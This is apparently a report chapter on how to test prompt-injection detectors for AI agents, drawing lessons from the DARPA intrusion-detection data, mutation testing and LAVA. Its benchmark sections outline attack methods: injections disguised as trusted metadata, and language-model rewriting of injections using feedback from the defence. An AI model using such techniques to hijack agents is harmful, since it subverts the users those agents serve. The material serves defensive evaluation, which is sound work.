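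The 1999 evaluation was carefully designed. Its corpus covers five weeks. Weeks 1 and 3 contain no attacks, so developers could train detectors on normal traffic, and week 2 contains 43 labelled attacks. Eight organisations prepared 18 systems with this data. Three months later they received weeks 4 and 5, which contain 201 attacks of 58 types, 40 of them new. The laboratory ranked the systems by the share of attacks they detected with at most ten false alarms a day, counting only the attacks each system was designed to detect. The best four detected between 40% and 55%.

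In his 2000 critique, *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh questioned the background traffic used in the evaluation. The laboratory claimed that this traffic resembled that of Air Force bases, but McHugh found no published evidence that detectors would raise as many false alarms on it as on real traffic. All false alarms in the evaluation should have come from the background traffic, so the false-alarm half of every result depended on it. Real networks also carry harmless traffic that looks hostile, such as sudden floods of packets from badly written software, and McHugh found no sign that the laboratory had included any.

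The simulated network also seemed to carry too little traffic. McHugh calculated average rates of 9 to 51 kilobits per second for four days of the 1998 data, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, a detector that raises ten false alarms a day on the simulated network would raise roughly 100 to 570 a day in that building.

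The choice of attacks was another problem. The 1998 data contain 114 attempts by ordinary users to take full control of a machine but only 64 probes, although probes were by far the most common hostile act on real networks. Most of the attacks in the test data also hit a handful of machines. A developer who noticed this during training could have ignored the other machines and avoided false alarms on them. McHugh accused nobody of doing this. He showed only that the laboratory hadn't ruled out such problems, and it was still unknown whether they had changed any scores.

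### A detector that reads one byte

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, answered this with a detector that they said "could not possibly work". It looks at a single byte in the first packet of each incoming connection. It records the values that byte takes during training, then raises an alarm during testing at any value it hasn't recorded, unless another unrecorded value appeared in the previous minute.

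They used weeks 1 and 2 to find promising bytes, trained on week 3, and tested on weeks 4 and 5. The recording they used shows 177 of the attacks in those two test weeks. They then repeated the test after mixing in an equal duration of real traffic from a university server.

| Byte examined | Attacks detected, simulated traffic | False alarms, simulated traffic | Attacks detected, mixed traffic | False alarms, mixed traffic |
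|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Sender's address, fourth byte | 71 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Sender's address, first byte | 64 | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Time-to-live counter | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| TCP window size, high byte | 15 | 2 | 7 | 112 |

A detector that used only the third byte of the sender's address detected 45% of the attacks, about as many as the leading systems in the official evaluation, with fewer than half the permitted false alarms. The same detector detected none of the attacks once real traffic was present.

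The detector had worked on the simulated traffic because that traffic varied so little. In weeks 1 and 3, only 29 outside addresses opened connections to the network, so an attack from any other address stood out. By contrast, the university server received connections from 24,924 addresses, 53% of which appeared only in the second half of the recording. Public web servers routinely receive requests from new addresses, so an unfamiliar address doesn't indicate an attack. With real traffic in the training data, the detector had probably seen every possible value of the third byte and so never raised an alarm.

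Other fields had similar artefacts. In many attack packets, the time-to-live counter, which limits how many routers a packet may pass through, was one lower than in normal traffic. Mahoney and Chan think this happened because the laboratory had generated the attacks and the background traffic on different physical machines. Most of AgentDrift's fictional users also revealed the label, because they appeared in only one kind of run. Using separate weeks for testing did not remove the artefacts from the DARPA corpus, because the same simulation had produced all five weeks.

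### Adding real traffic

Mahoney and Chan considered accurate simulation of internet traffic impractical, but thought that the laboratory had simulated most of the attacks correctly. They therefore proposed keeping the planted attacks and adding real traffic around them. Suppose a header field takes r_S different values in the simulated traffic and r_R in the real traffic. The number of values in the mixture, r_M, must satisfy

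max(r_S, r_R) ≤ r_M ≤ r_S + r_R.

For sender addresses, this puts r_M between 24,924 and 24,953. The mixture is therefore about as varied as real traffic, even though it still contains the simulated packets.

Mahoney and Chan then tested five anomaly detectors, four of which they had developed, on the simulated and mixed traffic. They called a detection legitimate if the feature that triggered it had a plausible connection to the attack. For example, a strange sender address is a legitimate clue to an attack that forges addresses, but not to an ordinary request to a public web server. They judged 159 of the 319 detections on simulated traffic legitimate, and 82 of the 107 on mixed traffic. Mixing cut questionable detections by 84%, but it also cut legitimate ones by 48%, so even detections with a plausible explanation had partly depended on unrealistically clean traffic.

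Mahoney and Chan admit that their criteria for legitimacy are somewhat subjective. Their real traffic came from one server and included attacks, since they found 33 suspicious web requests in it. Training on this traffic could have taught the detectors to accept some attacks, which would exaggerate the fall.

Mixing can also introduce a new shortcut. All the real traffic went to one server, so a detector could have told real packets from simulated ones by their destination address and modelled them separately. Mahoney and Chan changed addresses or detector rules to prevent this. They couldn't test for artefacts in telnet sessions, because the server had no telnet traffic to mix in.

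### Closed test settings and later corpora

Sommer and Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) gave a more general explanation of why anomaly detectors did well in research but were little used in practice. Machine learning is good at sorting new cases into classes it has examples of. Network operators don't have a fixed set of classes, because unfamiliar attacks and harmless behaviour keep appearing. Errors also have serious consequences for operators, and an alert about unusual traffic leaves them to work out whether it is hostile. The paper urged researchers to find out why a detector succeeds, as well as how often. The one-byte detector supports this advice, since its score alone looked respectable.

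Researchers kept using the DARPA data long after its faults were public. In *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (2009), Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues described it as still widely used and found another artefact, extreme variation in the traffic over time. Newer corpora have had faults too. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen found mistakes in how the popular CICIDS2017 corpus groups packets into connections and labels them.

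Corpus builders can check for some of these artefacts before release. King and colleagues compared benign and malicious sessions in ACE, their corpus of live agent runs, on the system-call features that best separate the two classes. The two medians match on each feature, and the classes differ in roughly the highest tenth of values. Benign agents in ACE also start programs, search files and contact outside addresses, so these activities alone don't reveal the label. The compared features therefore contain no artefact as crude as the DARPA addresses. An artefact could still affect only the extreme values, or appear only when a detector combines several features.

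### Estimating undiscovered faults

Software testers use planted faults to estimate how many real faults their tests have missed. They add S known faults to a program, a practice called fault seeding, and run their tests. If the tests find s of the seeded faults and n real ones, the estimated number of real faults is

N = n × S / s.

For example, suppose the tests find 40 of 50 seeded faults, or 80%, and also find 80 real faults. If they find real faults at the same rate, the program had 100 real faults and 20 are still undiscovered.

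The estimate assumes that tests find seeded and real faults equally often. If the tests find 80% of the seeded faults but only half of the real ones, the 80 real faults found are half of 160, and 80 remain undiscovered rather than the estimated 20. Even if the assumption is correct, the estimate is imprecise because of chance. With only 50 seeded faults, the 95% confidence interval around the 80% runs from about 67% to 89%, so the estimated total could be anywhere from 90 to 119.

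An operator who planted attacks in an agent's live traffic could make the same estimate and so obtain the attack rate, which is missing from incident records. But if the planted attacks were cruder than the real ones, the operator would underestimate how many real attacks went undetected.

Seeded faults can also be too hard to detect. Andrews (2005) found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while faults produced by mechanical rules resembled real ones. A tester who relied on the hand-planted faults would overestimate how many real faults remained.

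### Mutants and real software faults

Testers call these mechanically produced faults mutants. A mutation tool makes a small change to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign or deleting a statement, and runs the tests on the altered version. The mutation score is the share of mutants on which at least one test fails. Researchers often use it as a proxy for the share of real faults the tests would catch, which they can't measure directly.

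The evidence that mutants can stand in for real faults was thin until Just, Jalali and colleagues examined the question on a larger scale in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014). They point out that only one of the eight programs in the 2005 comparison contained real faults, and that other researchers who used a different mutation tool on that program found only a weak correlation between catching mutants and catching real faults.

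Just and colleagues searched the histories of five open-source Java programs for bug fixes. They kept 357 faults from 1,179 candidates, choosing those that a test could reproduce and that they could separate from unrelated code changes. They built pairs of test suites that differed only in one test, which exposed the real fault. If mutants resemble real faults, this test should also catch at least one mutant that the rest of the suite misses.

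| Test that exposed the real fault | Number of tests | Also caught a new mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Ran code that the other tests hadn't run | 222 | 209 (94%) |
| Ran no new code | 258 | 153 (59%) |
| All | 480 | 362 (75%) |

The 94% is weak evidence of resemblance because a test that runs new code will usually catch some of the mutants there, whatever it was meant to check. These tests caught an average of 28 new mutants each. The 59% is more informative because in those cases other tests had already run the same code. Even when one of these tests did catch new mutants, it usually caught only one to three.

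In this sense, 73% of the real faults had a matching mutant. Just and colleagues read through the other 95 and found that better mutation rules could have imitated 32 of them. In one of these, the programmer had searched a name for its first dot instead of its last, and a rule that swaps similar library functions would produce the same mistake. They saw no suitable rule for the remaining 63, about 17% of all the faults. In 37 of those, the programmer had used the wrong algorithm, and a small change to a correct program rarely turns it into a different algorithm. Generators of planted attacks probably have a similar limit, since rewording or moving an attack doesn't produce a new way of misleading an agent.

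A second experiment tested whether suites with higher mutation scores were better at catching real faults. Just and colleagues generated 35,141 test suites automatically and studied the 194 faults that some suites caught and others missed. To exclude the effect of running more code, they compared suites only on mutants in code that both had run. For 182 of the 194 faults, the suites that caught the fault had significantly higher scores. The probability that a suite that caught a fault scored higher than one that missed it averaged between 0.66 and 0.81, depending on the program. Chance would give 0.5, and researchers usually call 0.71 or more a large effect. Only the Closure compiler fell below 0.71.

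These results support using mutants to compare test suites. They don't show that a suite catching 80% of mutants will catch 80% of real faults, as the seeding estimate requires. Just and colleagues compare mutation scores without interpreting their absolute values. Those values may be too low because the count includes mutants that no test can catch, since they behave exactly like the original program. For prompt-injection detectors, even comparisons are doubtful, because Liu found that rankings on one benchmark hardly predicted rankings on another.

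The real faults were also limited to those that developers had noticed and fixed and that a test could reproduce. Faults that nobody had noticed may resemble mutants less.

### Bugs inserted for fuzzers

Mutation tools change code without regard to whether an attacker could exploit the result. LAVA, the system that Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues built for inserting bugs, adds ones that an input can trigger. It works in stages:

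1. It runs a program on a sample input and tracks which input bytes affect each value in memory.
2. It looks for bytes that the program has hardly altered, that are still available later in the run, and that have little effect on which instructions the program executes.
3. It adds code that causes a memory error, such as a write past the end of a buffer, when those bytes hold one particular value.
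4. It puts that value into the sample input, which shows that the bug can be triggered.

For instance, an image viewer might read a comment field from each file but never use it. LAVA could make the viewer crash when that field contains a chosen four-byte number. Ordinary images would still open normally, and a random guess at the number would have about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. The bug isn't obvious, but the developer knows exactly where it is.

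*Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (2016) reports that LAVA had added thousands of bugs to programs of 10,000 to 2 million lines. It proposes a service that would supply fresh corpora with unknown bugs on demand and grade tools automatically. Fresh corpora would stop developers from tuning a tool to particular bugs, but every corpus would still come from the same generator.

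A fuzzer can trigger LAVA's bugs without guessing by finding where the program compares input bytes with a fixed number and copying that number into the input. This technique is useful on real programs, which also contain such comparisons, but it won't help much with a bug caused by a wrong length calculation. A tool with only this technique could do very well on LAVA's bugs and poorly on others.

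In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021), Bundt and colleagues ran several fuzzers on programs that contained inserted bugs and, in some cases, known real ones. The fuzzers found many of the inserted bugs but none of the real ones. One likely reason is that the inserted bugs were closer to the parts of the program that fuzzers reach easily. LAVA chooses where to insert bugs by running the program on a sample input, so it can only use code that an ordinary run reaches.

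### Why mutants did better

The DARPA and mutation results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of a test. Mahoney and Chan found most of the problems in the simulated background. Mutation testing has none, because a mutant is a real program that differs from the original only by one small fault. Comparing the two therefore introduces no stray cue, such as a different machine's time-to-live counter. Mutation scores also don't depend on false alarms, which McHugh identified as the laboratory's least supported measurement.

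The methods also differ in whether tests or tools are fitted to the planted faults. The developers of the five Java programs wrote their tests to check the programs' intended behaviour, without a corpus of labelled mutants. A trained detector, however, is fitted to labelled examples and can learn any cue that separates the classes. Fuzzer developers don't have to train on LAVA's bugs, but they can get a similar result by adjusting their tools until the score rises. Mutation scores might also lose some value if developers wrote tests only to catch mutants.

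Agent corpora differ in the same way. TraceSafe's edited recordings are close to mutants, since the testers alter one step of a real run. AgentDrift is closer to the DARPA data because a generator supplied both the attacks and the harmless work. The comparison favours edited recordings for avoiding accidental cues, although they can't show how the agent would have reacted to the attack. It also suggests planting attacks among real benign runs, provided the detector can't tell the two sources apart.

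### Programmers don't adapt to tests

A programmer who chooses the wrong algorithm isn't trying to get past the test suite. Programmers' mistakes may change with their languages and tools, but they don't shift towards whatever the tests miss. We can therefore learn something about future faults by studying past ones, and it may be acceptable for mutants to leave out 17% of faults.

A gap of that size can grow when attackers adapt. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the attacks that resemble its corpus and none of the others. If 17% of attacks don't resemble the corpus, the detector's recall is about 75%. If attackers learn what gets through and use those attacks half the time, recall falls to 45%, even though the detector and the individual attacks are the same. Contestants who attacked agents and got feedback on each attempt deliberately made this sort of shift.

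Some cues in the DARPA data would have been easy for an attacker to remove. The only mail connections that didn't begin with the usual greeting came from two attacks on mail servers. Mahoney and Chan note that the greeting has nothing to do with how either attack works, and an attacker could add it. A detector that relied on its absence would also have raised false alarms on real traffic, where 3% of mail connections omit it.

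Developers of agent detectors could still borrow Just and colleagues' method. Whenever they update a detector because it missed a real attack, they could check whether the new version also catches planted attacks that the old one missed. If it usually does, their planted attacks resemble the known real ones. They would have to repeat the check with each update, because attackers may respond to it.

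## Combining internal corpora with external benchmarks

A team needs both planted and real attacks to check whether the planted ones resemble the real ones. It also needs both to test a detector before release, when few real attacks are available. It can plant attacks in its own corpus and download or commission an external benchmark. The two kinds of test measure different things, and external benchmarks also have faults.

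### What each source is good for

An internal corpus can reproduce the conditions in which the detector will be used. The bank in the loan case can record its own agent calling its credit, balance and fee tools, and can include customers who ask the agent to send a statement to an accountant. No public benchmark contains those tools, and Abbasi and colleagues found that unfamiliar tools alone could reverse the ranking of three detectors. The bank's own benign traffic also provides the best estimate of how many false alarms its analysts will have to read.

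Internal corpora are also good at catching regressions, which are new failures that an update introduces. It matters less here that the team wrote the attacks, because it is comparing two versions of a detector on the same cases. The comparison should go case by case. Suppose the old and new versions each catch 980 of 1,000 planted attacks, but the old version caught 15 of the 20 that the new version misses. The team would find these 15 regressions only by checking the individual results.

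The weakness of an internal corpus is that the same people choose the attacks and design the detector, as Pinjari and Saint-Germain did with AgentDrift and DriftNet. An external benchmark avoids this because its creators don't know what the detector looks for and don't share its developers' habits. A good external score is therefore better evidence than a good internal one, provided the benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

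### A simple filter and four public benchmarks

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that a simple defence could nearly exhaust the public benchmarks. They placed a language model, the Sanitizer, between an agent and its tools. It receives the user's task and a tool's output, and rewrites the output without anything that looks like an injected instruction. They used the same prompt for every benchmark. These are the results with GPT-4o as the agent:

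| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Sanitizer | Tasks completed without attacks, no defence | Tasks completed without attacks, Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 74.1% |
| τ-bench with added attacks | 56.1% | 0.0% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% | not measured | not measured |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% | 72.8% | 64.3% |

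Bhagwatkar and colleagues overstate their results when they claim perfect security on all four benchmarks, since 16.3% of the attacks on Agent Security Bench still succeeded. They blame the benchmark for these, because it counts any call to an attacker's tool as a successful attack, even though several of those tools do nothing harmful and return nothing suspicious.

The benchmark also adds the attacker's tools to the agent's shortlist, whether or not the agent selected them. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let an undefended agent choose freely from all the tools, including the attacker's, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. Most of the original successes therefore came from how the benchmark runs the agent. The benchmark's measure of usefulness checks only whether the agent called the expected tools, so a Llama 70B model got a perfect score by calling every tool available.

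They found subtler errors in AgentDojo. Some of its injections overwrite text that the agent needs, such as the items and amounts on a bill it has to pay, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack. One Slack task counts as complete only if the recipient's inbox gains exactly one message, so an agent that sends the right summary and another message also fails. Correcting such errors raised the share of tasks that an undefended agent completed under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. A team that judged its detector by how many tasks the agent still completed would have blamed the detector for some failures caused by the benchmark.

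InjecAgent doesn't measure task completion, which favours detectors that block too much. On τ-bench, a conventional injection detector stopped every attack, as the Sanitizer did, but with that detector the agent completed only 6.9% of its tasks when there were no attacks.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the main fault is that the attacks are weak, and they tested this on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with three stages of attack. They moved to a later stage only for the cases in which the earlier ones had failed:

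1. They used one of AgentDojo's existing attacks.
2. They used seven new templates that disguise the injection as trustworthy metadata, sometimes next to an obvious decoy.
3. They had a language model rewrite the injection over ten rounds, with knowledge of the defence and feedback from it.

Total attack success against the Sanitizer was 0% after the first stage, 12.5% after the second and 30.0% after the third. Against PromptArmor, another filter that uses a language model, it was 8.0%, 72.0% and 75.5%. Testing with only the existing attack would have understated the gap between the two filters, which was 8 percentage points after the first stage and 45.5 after the third. However, Bhagwatkar and colleagues wrote both the Sanitizer and the new templates, so this comparison has the same weakness as an internal corpus. PromptArmor's developers might have written templates that succeeded more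 often against the Sanitizer.

They recommend that researchers stop using InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, and use their corrected version of AgentDojo instead.

### Defences that ignore every instruction

The benign half of the benchmarks also has faults. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that the outside text in most benchmarks contains hardly any helpful instructions, so a defence can do well by treating every third-party instruction as an attack. On a real shopping site, an agent that ignored "Please log in first" couldn't finish the purchase. In AgentDojo, only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan after reading a tool's output, which favours defences that hold the agent to its first plan.

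Li, Wen and colleagues wrote 60 tasks about shopping, GitHub and daily life, and put at least one helpful instruction in the path of each. They placed injections only where an outsider could plausibly write, such as a web page's advertising banner. Pairing the user tasks in each of the three areas with that area's injection tasks, 28 in total, gave 560 attack cases. The following results are for GPT-4o:

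| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL converts the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside text. It would rank first if defences were judged on attack success alone, but only because the agent never completed a task. Its usefulness score of zero may be too low, since an operator who wrote policies for each set of tools might get more work out of it. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark of defences against prompt injection, excludes CaMeL from its tests on these tasks because those policies would have to be extensive.

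Recall and the FPR don't measure how many tasks an agent can still complete with a detector in place. Prompt Guard 2 hardly interfered when there were no attacks, but under attack the agent completed only about a fifth of its tasks. When the guard found an injection, it discarded the whole tool output, including the information the agent needed. A filter that removed only the injected sentence could have the same recall and FPR but let the agent complete far more tasks.

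Liu's team used different tasks and tools but found the same pattern of false alarms for the three detectors. ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard blocked most harmless tasks, and Prompt Guard 2 blocked hardly any. AgentDyn isn't strictly an external benchmark for PIGuard, because three of AgentDyn's authors, including Li, also built that detector. Their low score for PIGuard gives no sign of favouritism, though.

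AgentDyn is also small. A completion rate of 53.3% is 32 of 60 tasks, with a 95% interval from about 41% to 65%. Its tasks are new, but by default its attacks reuse AgentDojo's public "important instructions" wording. Li, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks are weak against the newest models. They also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which kept the runs going but removed a safeguard that a bank would probably use.

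### Public exposure and private test sets

Li, Wen and colleagues concentrated on older models because they thought newer ones, such as the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, had probably been trained on common attack templates. If they are right, a new model may resist the "important instructions" attack only because it was trained on that template. Developers can also fit a detector to a public benchmark without copying any of it, by trying many designs and keeping the one that scores best.

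Seeing a benchmark in training doesn't explain every high score. Bhagwatkar and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with the Sanitizer running on two models whose training data ended before AgentDojo's release in June 2024. Attack success stayed close to zero, so those attacks were easy to stop even for models that couldn't have seen the benchmark.

A private test set prevents memorisation because its owner never releases the text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme of this kind, AITE, in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, withholding the data is meant to make results more rigorous than those from conventional public benchmarks. Defense One (2026) reports that the voluntary programme starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. It therefore doesn't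 yet help test agent-security detectors.

Keeping a test set private prevents outsiders from finding its errors. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could diagnose flaws in Agent Security Bench because it was public. The owner of a private set can have a second team check it in confidence, and can publish it once nobody relies on it.

Secrecy also weakens with use. If the detector's developers host it on their own servers, they receive every attack in the set during the first test. Even if they see only the scores, they can use them to choose between versions. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good versions, each with a true recall of 60%, on 200 sealed attacks. If the versions' errors are independent, the best one will score about 66% by luck.

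### A procedure for combining them

A team can combine the two sources in the following order:

1. **Audit the overlap.** Search the detector's training data for the external attacks and their templates, as Liu did with PIGuard. This comes first because a match may mean retraining the detector or replacing part of the test. Someone outside the development team should do the search, or the developers will have read the sealed attacks before the test.
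2. **Freeze the detector.** Fix the model, any prompt it uses, the way it prepares text and what happens after a flag. If the detector calls a hosted language model, fix that model's version too, since the provider might otherwise change it between tests.
3. **Set the threshold on the team's own benign traffic.** If the bank handles 10,000 sessions a day and its analysts can read ten false alerts, it needs an FPR of 0.1%. The analysts should read the highest-scoring sessions before treating them as benign, because one of them may be a real attack. The team then measures the FPR on a later sample that played no part in choosing the threshold.
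4. **Run the sealed external attacks once.** Plant them in the team's own tool outputs, so that only the attacks are new. If the benchmark has its own environment, run the detector there as well, at the same threshold. A difference between the two results suggests trouble with unfamiliar tools or benign work.
5. **Report each source separately.** For each one, give the recall, the FPR, the number of cases and the number of distinct templates, and name who wrote the attacks.
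6. **Commission fresh attacks.** Pay outsiders to attack the frozen detector, and state what they know about it, what feedback they get and how many attempts they make.
7. **Retire used sets.** Once the developers have seen the attacks or acted on the scores, move the set into the internal corpus, where it can still catch regressions. Publishing it lets other people look for errors.

A team that gets a poor result at the fourth step should repair the detector. It then needs another sealed set to test whether the repair works on attacks other than the ones that prompted it.

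The fourth and sixth steps are expensive, and a small company may have to share a sealed set with others. Setting the threshold on the company's own traffic and reporting results separately for each source cost very little, so a limited budget doesn't justify skipping either.

### Why pooled scores mislead

Suppose a detector catches 98% of 9,000 internal attacks and 60% of 1,000 external ones. It catches 8,820 + 600 = 9,420 of the 10,000 attacks, a pooled recall of 94.2%. If the cases are independent, the large sample gives a narrow 95% interval of about 93.7% to 94.7%, but this estimates recall only for the 9:1 mix of internal and external attacks that the team chose.

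Pooling can also select the worse detector. In this invented comparison, the second detector is slightly weaker on internal attacks and much stronger on external ones:

| Detector | Recall, 9,000 internal attacks | Recall, 1,000 external attacks | Pooled recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 60% | 94.2% |
| B | 95% | 85% | 94.0% |

Detector A's pooled recall is 0.2 points higher than B's, although A misses 40% of the outsiders' attacks and B misses 15%. The team could widen A's lead without changing either detector by generating another 9,000 internal attacks. If each detector's recall on internal attacks stayed the same, pooled recall would rise to 96.0% for A and 94.5% for B.

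A weighted average of the internal and external figures would be legitimate if the weights matched the mixture of attacks the detector will face. Nobody knows that mixture, since incident records leave out attacks that went unnoticed. For a customer worried about attackers it has never encountered, the external figure is more relevant.

### Sample sizes and shared templates

The upper bound on the FPR after a test without false alarms comes from a short calculation. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no alarms in n independent benign runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

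(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

For 3,000 runs, the bound on the false-positive rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, a detector with 95% recall would have a precision of about 49% if one case in 1,000 were an attack.

This test is hard to pass. A detector with a true FPR of 0.1% would get through 3,000 runs without a false alarm only 5% of the time, and one with an FPR of 0.01% would still fail about a quarter of the time.

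The calculation assumes independent runs, but runs in an internal corpus often share templates. If a detector wrongly flags one request to send a statement to an accountant, it will probably flag others with the same wording. Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of runs per template and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the results within a template are. If ρ is 0, sharing a template makes no difference. If ρ is 1, every run from a template has the same result. Dividing the number of runs by D gives the effective sample size.

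Suppose the 3,000 benign runs come from 150 templates, with 20 runs each. The bound then depends on the assumed value of ρ:

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective number of runs | Upper bound on the FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 1,538 | 0.19% |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 625 | 0.48% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 286 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 150 | 2.0% |

At ρ = 0.2, the precision at the bound falls from 49% to about 17%. These bounds are approximate because the design effect is a formula for the variance of an average, not for a count of zero. The team can't estimate ρ from a test without alarms, since every run had the same result. They would have to estimate it from an earlier version of the detector, or from a lower threshold at which some runs raise alarms.

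The same arithmetic applies to attacks. Each of AgentDyn's 28 injection tasks occurs in 20 cases, so at ρ = 0.2 its 560 cases would provide about as much information as 117 independent ones. The cases also share user tasks, which would lower that number further. The invented detector that caught 60% of 1,000 external attacks would have a 95% interval of 57% to 63% if the attacks were independent. If they came from 50 templates of 20 attacks each, with the same ρ, the interval would widen to about 53% to 67%.

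Writing more variants of the same templates soon stops helping, because k templates give an effective sample size of at most k/ρ, however many variants the team generates. At ρ = 0.2, fifty templates are equivalent to at most 250 independent attacks. A team that commissions attacks should therefore pay for new templates before rewordings.

NIST proposes estimating such variation from the results instead of assuming it. Its report AI 800-3 applies generalised linear mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. This kind of regression can separate differences between test items from other sources of variation, and in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques did. The benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning, so the values found there wouldn't carry over to prompt injections, but a detector team could use the same method.

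### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

System cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models, also use both internal and external tests. Their prompt-injection figures mostly measure how often attacks hijack an agent rather than a detector's recall, but they show how much a result depends on who wrote the attacks and how many attempts the attacker had.

| Model | Attacks | Origin of the attacks | Attack success |
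|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection benchmark, 1 attempt | Gray Swan | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same benchmark, within 15 attempts | Gray Swan | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | Apparently Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Gray Swan | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injections by GPT-Red | OpenAI | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injections, average | OpenAI | 3.77% |

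*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the Gray Swan figures from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5. Anthropic ran this external benchmark on its own models and its rivals', and reported results for one attempt and for fifteen. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes the browser result to the same card. No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, which is a good result, but the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% even if the scenarios were independent.

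An earlier Anthropic card also separated these kinds of test, with one section for Gray Swan's benchmark and another for adaptive attackers. VentureBeat reports that the attack success rate in coding environments rose from 4.7% to 63.0% under persistent attempts by Shade, a Gray Swan tool that adapts by learning from its failures.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) rates the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported. It also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow at least some kinds of malicious instruction. Anthropic ran the card's agent-safety tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the results describe the model and not any detectors that protect it in use.

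OpenAI relies more on its own attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so it trained GPT-Red, a model that writes prompt injections, by having it compete with defending models. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also used GPT-Red's attacks to train every production release since GPT-5.3. The 0.05% failure rate is therefore close to a score on fresh examples from the generator that supplied the training data. It is good evidence that the training worked, but weak evidence about attackers whose methods differ from GPT-Red's.

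OpenAI tested GPT-Red on outside material, using a replica of the arena from Dziemian and colleagues' work. GPT-Red hijacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios excluded from its own training, while human attackers succeeded in only a small share. This shows that GPT-Red is a strong attacker, but not how well GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained to resist GPT-Red, withstands other attackers.

The indirect figure, 3.77%, comes from an August update to the GPT-5.6 card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that it measures success in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in production. It may not conflict with the higher rate of 20.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts about 44% of the time. A rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts would correspond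 to about 1.5% per attempt. Neither conversion is exact, because attempts on the same scenario aren't independent, but comparing 3.77% with 20.0% directly could lead to the wrong conclusion about which attacks were stronger.

The table of contents in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists outside evaluators under alignment and monitorability but not under prompt injection, though the prompt-injection section itself may still include outside attacks.

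Who pays for an external test also matters, because a developer that uses an outside company's benchmark in its own card still decides what to publish. Gray Swan has since started its own public tracker, which includes indirect injection. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports Gray Swan's statement that it funds these assessments itself and controls the conclusions. Across 15 attacks, the probability of compromise ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open Nvidia model. Gray Swan has commercial ties to Nvidia, with which it develops safety tests, but Nvidia's model still had the worst result.

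### Official guidance

Governments have published more advice on running benchmarks than on combining them with outside attacks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft about testing language models. Its voluntary guidance is meant to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible.

NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover adversarial probing of safeguards. It also excludes agent evaluations, although many of its practices apply to them, and refers readers to AI 800-2 and a METR protocol for the additional problems these evaluations raise. It does not cover how evaluators should build their own tests or interpret the results, so it gives no guidance on whether a team should pool its internal and external scores.
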